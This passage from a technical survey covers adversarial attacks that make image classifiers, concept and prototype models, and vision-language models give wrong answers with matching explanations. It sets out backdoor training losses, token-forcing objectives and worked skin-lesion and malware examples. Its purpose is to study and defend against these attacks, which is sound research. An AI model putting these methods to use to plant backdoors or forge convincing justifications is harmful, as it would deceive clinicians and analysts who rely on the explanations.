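One step of the proof does extend to joint attacks. The limit on second derivatives holds for every input, so the gradient of any single class score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, even if the prediction changes. However, a misclassification also switches the explainer from the "malignant" score to the "benign" score. The gradients of these scores may differ even on the unaltered photograph, and smoothing does not remove that difference. Curvature therefore accounts for how much an attacker can alter the explanation beyond the change caused by switching classes.

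Recent theory also limits the curvature account to certain explainers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) links the curvature to how developers train the network. Under idealised assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, a higher learning rate (larger training steps) lowers expected curvature and so makes gradient maps steadier.

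For maps made from attention weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues find that entropy matters instead. Attention weights determine how much a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, draws on each part of its input. They usually add up to 1, and entropy measures how evenly they are spread. The paper proves that a layer that can reach lower entropy allows larger changes in its weights. If a layer always spreads its attention almost evenly over four patches of a picture, each weight stays near 0.25 and an attacker can change it only a little. If the layer can concentrate on one patch, an attacker may be able to shift all of that weight to another.

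Higher learning rates can lower the minimum entropy, so the same training choice may protect gradient maps but weaken attention maps. The proof limits which attention patterns are possible but does not show that a small input change can produce them. Neither result requires the answer to change.

### The prediction–interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their view, an explainer often describes only part of what drives the classifier, and an attacker can use the rest to control the answer. They call this the prediction–interpretation gap and present it as "one possible cause" of the vulnerability.

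A gap can exist even without curvature. Suppose the explainer for the linear classifier reports features 1 and 2 but omits feature 3. An attacker who raises feature 3 from 0.3 to 0.56 changes the score to −0.02 and the answer to B, but the explanation stays the same. The omission also lowers the budget needed for a class-consistent explanation from 0.14 to just over 0.083, because feature 2 is now the only visible reason for B.

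Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap between explainer and model arises because each type of explainer captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour. For example, a gradient map uses only the gradient, while a method that masks parts of the picture uses the prediction but not the network's internal representations. CAM uses those representations but not the relation between the input and the prediction. To fool an explainer, the attacker only has to make the altered picture look normal in the one aspect it captures.

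Their experiments showed that they could produce a wrong class and a heatmap that were both chosen at random, and that heatmaps forged for one explainer rarely carried over to another. The first result shows that an attacker can steer the two outputs separately, but a sharply curved network could also allow this for gradient maps. The second result is better evidence for the gap because it suggests that different explainers constrain the attacker differently.

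*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why gradients can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a model's behaviour on them does not determine its gradient in directions that lead away from them. If feature 3 were 0.3 in all real data, a developer could change its weight from −2 to −20 and add 5.4 to the score without changing any prediction on real data. The gradient map would then show feature 3 as by far the most important. The theorem concerns changes to the model rather than the input, but it shows that correct predictions do not guarantee a meaningful gradient map.

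### Objections to the gap

Some results suggest that the answer and the explanation are harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove one such result for integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. Its contributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For two classes, they show that the prediction cannot change by more than the total change in the explanation, if the original input is the baseline for measuring that change.

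The linear classifier illustrates the inequality. Both attacks in the table move the score by 0.6, so each must change the contributions by a total of at least 0.6. The attack on the answer alone changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.6. The joint attack changes them by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a total of 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental conflict between the attacker's goals, but do not think it rules out attacks. A small change in the prediction may be enough to cross the decision boundary, while a person may notice only a much larger change in the explanation. The conflict also affects only attackers who want to preserve the explanation. An attacker who wants the explanation to match the wrong class needs it to change, and the inequality does not rule out a change that makes the wrong answer seem plausible.

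*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that it is difficult to change a prediction without also changing the explanation, if the explanation is measured properly. If this is right, some attacks appear to preserve the explanation partly because the measures used miss the change. The result would help a monitoring program that can compute a proper measure, but it is less useful to the dermatologist, who has no original heatmap for comparison.

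An attacker may also find it difficult to produce a particular new explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for time series, where a simple attack on the answer scatters importance outside the region the attacker wants.

### What the two accounts predict

The accounts differ on which part of the system is weak. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the attack, and they attribute the fragility to the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to what the explainer leaves out. The table lists the predictions that follow from each account.

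| Situation | Curvature | Prediction–interpretation gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model is linear | The gradient map cannot change | An attack can still exploit a feature that the explainer omits |
| Developers make the network smoother | Gradient maps become harder to steer | The attacker can still use whatever the explainer omits |
| The user checks the altered input with another explainer | The forgery may carry over if both explainers use gradients | The forgery often fails if the explainers capture different aspects |
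| The explainer describes the classifier more completely | A sharply curved network remains vulnerable | The attacker has less freedom |

The accounts are compatible, and they overlap for gradient maps. A gradient describes the network at a single point, and the more sharply the surface curves, the smaller the region around that point where the description holds. The transfer experiments cannot fully distinguish between the accounts, because Zhang and colleagues compared four explainers of different types, only one of which was based on gradients.

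Closing the gap would not by itself prevent explanation-consistent misclassification. Logic-based explanations, for instance, are faithful to the classifier by construction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines one kind as a smallest set of features that, if held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within a given distance. For the linear classifier's original input and a distance of 0.12, fixing feature 1 is enough, because the other two features can lower the score by only 0.36. Once an attacker has moved the input into class B, the same method produces an equally valid reason for B.

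### Self-explaining models

Both accounts mainly concern post-hoc explainers, so applying them to self-explaining models requires some inference. For example, a model might first score the concepts "ragged border" and "uneven colour", then compute the diagnosis from those two scores alone. The bound on gradient maps does not apply to this model, because the reasons it displays are not gradients. Its fragility depends on how quickly the concept scores change when someone alters the photograph, and they can change quickly even if the model has no curvature.

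The diagnosis also depends only on the displayed concept scores, so an attacker cannot change it while preserving the explanation exactly. To get "benign", the attacker has to change the scores, for example by making the model score the border as smooth. The new explanation then fits the wrong answer, so a design that rules out preserved explanations can make every successful attack produce a class-consistent one. A dermatologist who looks at the border may still see that the stated reason is false.

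The argument holds only if the answer depends solely on the displayed reasons. A model that writes a sentence beside its diagnosis may not meet this condition, since its answer can depend on information the sentence omits. The gap can then reappear within a single model, and an attacker might change the answer, the sentence or both.

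## Experiments on models that state their own reasons

An attacker who changes a self-explaining model's answer may also change its reasons, because the model produces both from the same input. The model's design affects how closely the reasons follow the answer. Some models compute the answer from named properties, such as "ragged border", or report such properties alongside the answer. Prototype networks compare parts of the picture with stored examples. Language models write the answer and the reason as text.

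### Attributes that move towards the wrong class

Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, investigated what happens to a model's named properties when an attack changes its answer. An attribute is a visible property, such as "blue head", that annotators have recorded for each class. The model takes the features $\theta(x)$ that an image network extracts from a picture and multiplies them by a learned matrix $W$ to get a score for each attribute. It then chooses the class $y$ whose recorded attributes $\phi(y)$ are nearest:

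$$\hat a(x) = \theta(x)^\top W, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_y \lVert \hat a(x) - \phi(y) \rVert$$

The researchers used a dataset of birds (200 classes, 312 attributes), one of animals (50 classes, 85 attributes) and a larger one that includes fruit (230 classes, 359 attributes). They altered the pictures to fool an ordinary classifier, with perturbation budgets of up to 0.12, then gave them to the attribute model. Although the attack did not target the attributes, for most misclassified pictures the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the right one. For example, a painted bunting with a red belly and a blue head was misclassified as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes included "white belly" and "white head".

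The attacker got these matching reasons without extra effort, partly because of the model's design. A model that always picks the class with the nearest attributes can hardly misclassify a picture without predicting attributes near those of the wrong class. The small size of the shift is more informative. For the animals and the larger dataset, the predicted attributes typically moved less than the distance between the recorded attributes of the two classes.

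Suppose the recorded values for "ragged border" and "uneven colour" are (1, 1) for malignant lesions and (0, 0) for benign ones. An attack that moves a lesion's scores from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.5) makes "benign" the nearer class. But a dermatologist reading the new scores would see a borderline lesion, not a typical benign one.

Gulshad and colleagues also checked whether the pictures contained the properties that the model reported. They used a separate object detector that could recognise 400 properties and draw a box around each. In the altered pictures, it found properties that the correct and wrong classes share, such as "brown wing" and "long tail", but it usually could not find those that belonged only to the wrong class. For example, when an attack made the model classify a strawberry as a mango, the detector found no evidence for "has nutlets" or "is big".

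The researchers conclude that the picture contains no visual evidence for these attributes. They illustrate this with selected pictures but don't report how often it happens, and a detector with a limited vocabulary might miss properties that are present. Still, the examples show that a reason can fit the wrong class and describe the picture falsely. The examples also suggest that attackers do better with a wrong class that resembles the right one. When the researchers chose the target class at random, the two classes shared few attributes, and in one example the detector found none of the reported attributes.

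Similar changes occur inside networks trained without named properties. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary attacks alter identifiable concepts in a network's inner layers, such as a car's windshield. The attack with the smallest perturbations changed the fewest concepts, so an attacker who keeps perturbations small may leave much of the original evidence intact.

Evidence can also fit both the correct class and the wrong one before any attack. Sky, for example, is an equally good reason for "airplane" and "bird". *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) gives two examples in which an attack changed the network's answer from "airplane" to "bird". The network's attention to the concept "airplane" fell, while the region it associated with "sky" grew.

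### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, like the earlier model that scores a lesion's border and colour, computes its answer only from concept scores. According to *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), one network estimates the probability of each concept, and a second component, often linear, computes the class from those probabilities. If a system shows only whether each concept is present or absent, users can miss a change in the probabilities.

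Suppose a model outputs "malignant" if the probabilities of "ragged border" and "uneven colour" add up to more than 1.3, and lists a concept as present if its probability is at least 0.5. The original lesion has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7. If an attacker lowers them to 0.69 and 0.59, the total falls to 1.28 and the answer becomes "benign". The model still lists a ragged border and uneven colour, so the reasons contradict the answer.

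*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) proposes an attack that changes a model's predicted class but preserves its explanation, which consists of the concepts it predicts. The attack uses projected gradient descent to change the class, and checks at each step whether any concept prediction is about to change. If one is, the algorithm cancels or reverses the changes to the pixels responsible. The altered picture looks the same and yields the same concepts but a different class.

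#### How much more a matching reason costs

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates the smallest change in the concept scores that makes a target class $t$ overtake the true class $y$. For a linear second component, it is essentially

$$\delta = \frac{\beta}{\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert = \frac{\beta}{\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert}$$

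Here $\beta$ is the true class's lead over the target, and $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the two classes' weights on the concepts. The formula changes every concept whose weight differs between the classes, in proportion to that difference.

In the lesion example, "malignant" leads by 1.7 − 1.3 = 0.4 and the weight difference is (−1, −1). The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore (−0.2, −0.2), which has a length of about 0.28 and moves the probabilities to (0.7, 0.6). Both concepts still appear as present. To remove them from the display, the attacker must lower both probabilities to just under 0.5, a change of about (−0.4, −0.3) with a length of 0.5. A matching reason thus requires a change in the concept probabilities about three-quarters larger than the wrong answer alone does.

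Sridhar tested a model with 312 concepts on 15 bird species and reports that an attack needed a change of about 0.46. A change of that size could move one concept from 0.5 to 0.96, or all 312 concepts by only 0.026 each. In the second case, a display that shows each concept as yes or no might not change.

The paper motivates the attack with a skin-lesion model in which an attacker suppresses "irregular border" to get "benign". The formula changes the concept scores directly, but an attacker with a photograph can only change pixels. Sridhar shows that if the concept scores can change at most $L$ times as fast as the picture, a concept change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ requires a pixel change of at least $\lVert\delta\rVert / L$. This bound sets a minimum pixel change but does not prove that a pixel change within the attacker's budget can produce the concept change.

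#### Changing the concepts by changing pixels

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) altered the pixels to change the concepts the model predicted but not the class. They used 500 test pictures from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays. They left out pictures that the model had misclassified or whose concepts it had predicted poorly.

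In their erasure attack, they tried to remove one concept at a time. The table shows how often this succeeded for two ways of training the model. In joint training, the model learns concepts and classes together. In sequential training, it learns the concepts first and does not revise them while learning the classes.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
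| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |

Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because the concepts can pick up accidental correlations with the class. Developers may still prefer joint training because it makes class predictions more accurate.

Another of their attacks tried to remove existing concepts and add new ones at the same time. For birds, it aimed to do this without changing the predicted species. Under joint training, the bird concept lists from before and after the attack had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.20, which is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten concepts with that similarity would share about three.

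These results show that changing pixels can change most of a concept list, which helps an attacker who wants a wrong answer with a matching list. But if a model can give the same answer with a very different list, its reasons are only loosely connected to its answer, so causing a wrong answer may not produce a list that matches it.

Sinha and colleagues also ran a standard adversarial attack that ignored the concepts. It erased only 0% to 4% of the targeted concepts, so ordinary attacks may leave them intact. The paper does not make clear whether this attack changed the predicted class, so the figure does not show how often an ordinary misclassification also introduces new concepts.

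#### Planting a pattern of concepts

An attacker with access to the training data can make a model associate concepts with a wrong class. *CAT* (2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a combination of concepts instead of a coloured square. According to *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence, the attacker selects the least relevant concepts, sets them to chosen values and adds this pattern to the training data.

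The poisoned model learns to treat the pattern as evidence for the attacker's class. A person would probably not see it as evidence, since the attacker chose concepts with little bearing on the classification. For example, the model might call a lesion "benign" and give reasons that include details about hair or skin tone, which do not support that label. A dermatologist could find the explanation irrelevant even if it is faithful to the poisoned model.

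### Prototype networks

A prototype network bases its answer on how closely parts of the picture match patterns it has learned. In PIP-Net, one such network, each prototype $k$ gets a presence score $p_k$ between 0 and 1, and the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_{k,c}, \qquad \theta_{k,c} \ge 0$$

The weights $\theta_{k,c}$ cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. Suppose a "ragged border" prototype has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for "malignant", while a "smooth surface" prototype has a presence of 0.2 and a weight of 3 for "benign". "Malignant" scores 1.8 and "benign" scores 0.6. If an attack raises the presence of "smooth surface" to 0.7, "benign" wins with 2.1. The model can then show a matching reason, because the winning class always has at least one prototype that added to its score.

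This guarantees a match only by the network's own measure of similarity. PIP-Net's prototypes have no names, and people interpret them by looking at the picture patches that match them best. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek show how far a network's measure of similarity can be from a person's judgment. They started with ProtoViT, a bird classifier that stores parts of training pictures as prototypes, and replaced each part with the most similar part of a car photograph. After further training, the best of three versions still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. The explanation for one bird matched its eye to a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

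The answers in that experiment were mostly right, so it did not produce explanation-consistent misclassifications. But it shows that a high similarity score does not always reflect a resemblance that people would accept as a reason. The problem may be harder to notice when the system shows only small patches, since a dark car window can look rather like a black bird's head.

#### Backdoors that keep or change the reasons

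Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net models that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They continued training each model on copies of the pictures that had a small patch in one corner and the opposite label. The patch was one of four different patches and could appear in any corner.

In the "disguising" attack, the training also penalised any difference between the model's internal representations of the patched picture and the original, to try to preserve the explanation. The "red herring" attack had no such penalty, so the explanation was free to change. The table shows how often the patch changed the answer, as the range across three types of network.

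| Task | Disguising attack | Red herring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 81.6–91.0% | 89.1–97.3% |
| Bone X-rays | 74.6–83.6% | 77.9–95.8% |

All six models changed their answers more often when the explanation was free to change. Other training settings also differed between the attacks, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Still, we would expect this pattern if preserving the old reasons makes the answer harder to change.

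The paper is less clear about how well the new reasons fit the new answers. It describes the red herring as providing "more convincing evidence in favor of the changed prediction" in one place and as contradicting the prediction in another. The success rates measure only whether the answer changed. The researchers also measured the difference from the original explanation, which the patch increased on average 26-fold in the red herring attack and 1.3-fold in the disguising attack. But an explanation that differs greatly from the original could match the new answer, contradict it or be irrelevant to it.

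With certain patches or corners, the model also revealed the attack by highlighting the patch as a reason, or did not change its answer. An attacker has to conceal the patch in the explanations for both classes, because a user can ask why the model did not choose the original class, and the answer may point to the patch.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications, because a person can compare named concepts with the picture. They add that no one had studied backdoors in these models, but *CAT* had described such a backdoor the year before.

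### Answer first or reason first

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. A model that gives an answer $a$ and a reason $r$ for an input $x$ can write them in either order:

$$P(a \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

On the left, the model chooses the answer first and then writes a reason that depends on it. On the right, it writes the reason first and then chooses an answer that depends on the reason.

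Models learn from text in which reasons usually support the answers they accompany, so a reason written after a wrong answer tends to support that answer. Suppose the altered photograph alone would make a model describe the lesion's border as "ragged" rather than "smooth" with odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that, in the training data, doctors label smooth lesions "benign" nine times as often as ragged ones. If the model has already written "benign" and combines the two pieces of evidence independently, the odds become 7 × 1 to 3 × 9, or 7 to 27. It then writes "smooth" 79% of the time, so an attacker who changes only the answer usually gets a matching reason too.

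If the reason comes first, the same tendency works against the attacker. Once the model has written "the border is ragged", it is more likely to continue with "malignant". The attacker can change the description too, and the wrong answer then follows naturally. Or the attacker can force the wrong answer despite the description. This is possible because the answer also depends directly on the picture, but the reason would then contradict the answer.

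On this reasoning, having the model write its reason before its answer should make it harder for an attacker to get a matching wrong reason. The benefit disappears if the system reasons first but then writes a separate justification for the user, because that justification comes after the answer. Researchers could measure the size of the effect by giving the same altered pictures to the same model twice, once with the reason first and once with the answer first.

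### An activity and its justification

In the 2023 workshop paper *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro attacked NLX-GPT, a model that names the activity in a photograph and justifies its answer in a sentence. NLX-GPT combines an image encoder with a small language model. Its developers trained it on photographs, each labelled with an activity and three explanations for that activity.

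The attackers could see the model's output but not its internal workings. They changed a photograph's colours or applied filters that altered properties such as contrast and sharpness. They left human skin alone because people notice odd skin colours. They kept whichever version came closest to their goal. The test covered 1,829 photographs in which the model had initially recognised the activity.

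Baia and colleagues wanted to break the link between the answer and the reason, so they changed one and kept the other:

- With a changed activity and a similar explanation as the goal, the attacks succeeded on 43% to 65% of photographs, depending on the method.
- With the same activity and a different explanation as the goal, they succeeded on 49% to 78%.

To compare explanations, the researchers used a second model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were on a scale from 0 to 1. "He is standing on a bridge with a backpack on his back" and "he is wearing a backpack and standing on a bridge" scored 0.97. The first sentence and one about a man in a field with a frisbee still scored 0.69. Based on eleven people's ratings of sample pairs, the researchers counted two explanations as similar if they scored at least 0.85.

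They chose not to attack the activity and the explanation together because they thought this would resemble existing attacks that change a picture's whole caption. They considered their own task harder because an attack had to meet several conditions at once. The experiment therefore does not directly test explanation-consistent misclassification.

Two side results come closer to it. In both, the explanation often changed along with the activity, although the attacker had no goal for the explanation. When the researchers tried to change only the activity with one of their filtering methods, the explanation also changed in about 66% of the successful attacks. An older colouring method changed the activity in about 80% of photographs. In 37% of all photographs it did so while the explanation stayed similar, which implies that the explanation changed in a little over half of its successful attacks.

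The researchers did not check whether the new explanations supported the new activities. A changed explanation might fit the wrong activity, the original one or neither. An explanation similar to the original might fit both activities, since a man with a backpack on a bridge could be hiking or commuting.

### Vision-language models

Larger vision-language models answer open-ended questions about pictures, so a user can ask for a diagnosis and a reason in the same message. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connecting component converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the text. An attacker can target different parts of this process.

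*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies attacks on the encoder. In the targeted version, the attacker alters the picture until the encoder's representation of it aligns with a chosen target. The attacker needs full access to the encoder but not to the rest of the system. Many products share open-source encoders, so an attacker can prepare a picture on a public copy and then use that picture against any system built on the same encoder.

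This method could produce a matching reason without targeting the explanation separately. If the target is a photograph of a benign lesion, the language model receives a description of a benign lesion. That description would support both the label and the reason, so the order in which the model wrote them would matter less. But the reason might describe the target photograph, so a dermatologist could read about a small, round spot while looking at a large, ragged one.

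An attacker can also aim at the text itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, report that changes too small to notice can "precisely manipulate each output token". In principle, this kind of attack can make a model write a whole sentence of the attacker's choice. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of that sentence, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes

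$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid x + \delta,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

as small as possible. The sentence could be "benign, because the middle is smooth and evenly brown". This would turn explanation-consistent misclassification into a special case of controlling the text, and the attacker could choose a reason that is true of the picture. The later tokens may also need less help from the perturbation, because a model that has written "benign, because" already tends to continue with a supporting reason.

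Baia and colleagues review earlier attacks that force captioning models to include chosen keywords, either anywhere in the text or at set positions. An attacker could specify only "benign" and "smooth" and leave the rest of the sentence to the model.

#### When the attack fails to reach the text

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes cases in which an attack alters the image encoder's output inside a vision-language model but does not change the text the model produces. The perturbation has to survive the encoder, the connecting component and the language model to change that text. Researchers had previously developed a measure based on image texture to predict which images are easy to attack in older image classifiers. The paper reports that this measure had no predictive power for vision-language models, so findings from the older classifiers may not carry over.

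An attack can also change the text without giving the attacker control over what it says. *VisInject* (2026) scores outputs separately for disruption (the response has changed) and injection (the response contains what the attacker wanted). The dataset has 6,615 pairs of responses and 147 altered photographs. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers compared its judgements with human labels on 100 pairs.

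A disrupted response can give a wrong label and a matching reason without being believable. For example, it might call a malignant lesion a coffee stain and describe the cup, which no dermatologist would believe. To deceive a clinic, an attack must produce a plausible wrong diagnosis and a reason that fits it, so a high rate of disruption alone is weak evidence of danger.

#### Asking the model more questions

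A model that gives a matching reason for a wrong answer may contradict that reason when the user asks further questions. *PDA* (2026) proposes a defence that rephrases a question in several ways, breaks it into smaller questions and combines the answers. Its examples include pictures that an attacker altered so that a model misidentified a type of soup, the colour of someone's clothes or whether a scene was in daylight. In these cases, some versions of the question still produced the attacker's answer, but most answers supported the right one.

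For a lesion, this would mean the model says "benign, because the middle is smooth" but describes a ragged border when asked about the border. The attack would have changed the answer to one question but not everything the model can report about the picture. The examples are a selection of successful defences, so they do not show how often this happens. An attack that replaces the encoder's whole representation might also withstand more questions than one that forces the model to output a single sentence.

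### Scoring whether the reason matches

These experiments use several measures of how an explanation changes. The table shows what each can establish.

| Source | What the measure compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gulshad and colleagues | Predicted attributes with those of the wrong and right classes | Whether the picture shows the attributes |
| Sinha and colleagues | Concept lists before and after the attack | Whether the new list fits the class |
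| *Birds look like cars* | Internal representations of the prototypes before and after | Whether the new prototypes support the new class |
| Baia and colleagues | Meaning of the sentences before and after | Whether either sentence supports the activity |
| *VisInject* | The response with the original one and with the attacker's intended content | Whether the label and the reason agree |

Only the comparison with the wrong class's attributes measures class consistency, and it requires a list of attributes for every class. Researchers could test written reasons directly by hiding the label and asking a person, or another model, which class the text supports.

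A reason such as "it looks like a harmless mole" would pass this test without offering any evidence, because it practically repeats the label. The researchers would need to run the test on unaltered pictures as well, since a model whose reasons are often vague would score poorly even without an attack. If another model is the judge, it should not see the altered picture, because the perturbation might deceive it too.

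A separate check would be whether the reason is true of the picture. A reason that passes both checks, such as the smooth middle of the lesion, gives the reader the least to object to.

The side results of Baia and colleagues give a rough idea of how often the explanation might contradict the answer. When an attack on the activity alone succeeded, the explanation stayed similar in about a third to a little under half of cases. Some of these similar explanations would have suited the new activity, and some of the changed ones may have contradicted it, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

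### Whether built-in reasons help the attacker

When a model states its own reasons, an attack aimed only at the answer often changes the reasons to match, at least partly. The evidence is clearest for attribute models, where attacks that ignored the attributes still moved the attributes towards the wrong class, although the design makes this likely. In the activity model, changing the answer alone changed the explanation more often than not. The prototype experiments also support this, since the backdoors worked more often when the reasons were free to change.

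When an attack targets only the answer, any matching reason it produces is a weaker match than an attacker would want. The reason may rest on borderline scores, a prototype that only the network rates as similar, or a property that the picture visibly lacks. A yes-or-no list of concepts may even still contradict the answer. To get a reason that both fits the wrong answer and is true of the picture, the attacker has to choose the wrong class carefully or control the explanation as well. In the constructed lesion example, controlling both required a change in the concept scores about three-quarters larger than changing the answer alone.

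Built-in reasons can therefore make a convincing attack harder if the system shows them in enough detail to check and the answer depends on them. A short justification written after the answer is not detailed enough to check, and the answer does not depend on it.

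## Attacks through altered models, limited access and deployed systems

Many attacks on explanations assume white-box access but change only the input. Some attackers can do more because they train the model or can replace it. Others have only black-box access to a finished system. An attacker's access affects how easily she can cause a wrong answer, and it has an even greater effect on how well she can choose the reason the model gives.

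### Training a model to give a chosen answer and reason

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, planted backdoors that control both the predicted class and the heatmap. They called these "blinding attacks" in an earlier version, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The attacker does the difficult work once, during training, and afterwards anyone who knows the trigger can add it to any picture without computing a new perturbation. In the clinic, the trigger could be a coloured sticker beside the lesion.

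The researchers assume that the attacker controls the training process. They point out that developers often outsource training to commercial platforms, and that an intruder could replace a deployed model with an altered one.

The attacker starts with a working classifier and continues its training on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures that contain the trigger. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

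$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\left(h(x;\theta), r_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h(x;\theta)$ is the model's heatmap and $r_x$ is the heatmap the attacker wants. The first term is large when the model gives label $y$ a low probability, and the second measures how much the two heatmaps differ. Vadillo and colleagues used a loss of the same form but changed the pixels instead of the weights. For ordinary pictures, $y$ is the true class and $r_x$ is the original model's heatmap, so the model keeps behaving normally. For pictures with the trigger, the attacker chooses both $y$ and $r_x$.

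Training on this loss requires second derivatives, because many heatmaps are computed from gradients. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero, so it provides no useful signal for training. Noppel and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus during training and put them back afterwards. This kind of smoothing can protect an explanation from altered inputs, but here it helps an attacker alter the model.

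They tested three variants on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with a network that originally classified 91.9% of them correctly. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture. The explainers were plain gradient maps, Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer. The ranges in the table cover all three explainers and two ways of measuring the difference between heatmaps.

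| Variant | Heatmap when the trigger is present | Accuracy without the trigger | Answer when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | A square | 91.0–91.8% | Still correct for 81.6–89.3% of pictures |
| Red herring | A square, a random pattern or the inverse of the original map | 91.0–92.1% | "Automobile" for 99.4–100% |
| Full disguise | The original map | 90.9–91.9% | "Automobile" for 99.8–100% |

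The altered models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a routine accuracy test would probably not reveal the backdoor. On a second dataset, of German traffic signs, the two variants that change the answer lowered accuracy from 98.4% to between 95.9% and 97.8%, and the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time.

These success rates count only the model's answer. How well the attacker controlled the heatmap depended on the explainer. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM and the layer-by-layer method matched the random pattern almost exactly. Gradient maps were harder to control because they consist of scattered bright points, and the attack did not reliably make them match the inverted map.

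### Which backdoors give a reason that fits

None of the red-herring explanations for pictures gives a reason for "automobile". A square supports no class. Noppel and colleagues chose the random pattern to suggest that the explainer had failed, so that an analyst would exclude the picture. The inverted map highlights whatever the original map ignored, which could include a road but usually not a car.

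Full disguise preserves the explanation. In one example, the model calls a picture of a dog an "automobile" while the heatmap highlights the dog's head. This hides the trigger, but anyone who looks at the picture will see that the answer is wrong.

A matching heatmap would need a different target for each picture, because the evidence for a class can appear anywhere. The loss allows this, since $r_x$ can vary with the picture. For the malignant lesion, the attacker could use the original model to generate a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that most support "benign", and use that as the target. Noppel and colleagues did not test such a target on pictures.

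They did test a matching reason on malware, using DREBIN, a detector that describes each Android app by features such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. The dataset had 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The researchers trained a small neural network on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. As the trigger, they added ten rare web addresses to an app. Adding them does not affect how the app works, and the addresses do not have to exist, because DREBIN reads the app's code without running it.

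The target explanation was a list of the ten features most common in harmless apps, or "goodware". The researchers chose ten because an analyst can easily check that many. When the trigger was present, the network classified every malicious app as goodware, and its ten most important features overlapped with the target list by 99.9% on average. Without the trigger, the top ten still overlapped with the original network's by 88.3%.

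This is the researchers' only experiment designed to produce an explanation-consistent misclassification. They explain that full disguise would be useless here because an attacker gains nothing from a "goodware" label if the explanation lists malware features.

However, the match is weaker than the overlap suggests, because a feature can be common in goodware without being evidence for it. If, for example, 95% of harmless apps and 90% of malicious ones request internet access, the request multiplies the odds that an app is harmless by 95/90, or only about 1.06. For one malicious app in the paper, the reasons after the attack include internet access and the entry that places an app in the phone's menu, which almost any app might have. They also include a form of encoding that can hide text, which an analyst might find suspicious. Three of the ten features were already in the app's top ten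 before the attack.

The listed features may also be missing from the app, because the explainer was a gradient map, which can give a high score to a feature the app lacks. Noppel and colleagues measured how closely the list matched their target. They did not report whether each app contained the listed features, and did not show the lists to analysts.

### Knowing the explainer

An attacker who controls training does not necessarily control every explainer that someone might apply later. Noppel and colleagues trained explanation-only backdoors against one explainer and tested them on the others. A backdoor trained against Grad-CAM produced heatmaps whose average error from the target was 0.04 under Grad-CAM, 0.35 under the layer-by-layer method and 2.3 under gradient maps.

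When the researchers trained against all three explainers at once, the error was 0.05 or less for each. An attacker who doesn't know which explainer the system uses would have to train against every likely one, which the researchers consider probably too demanding in practice. But the attacker may be able to find out which one it uses from the product's documentation.

### Attacks that see only the scores

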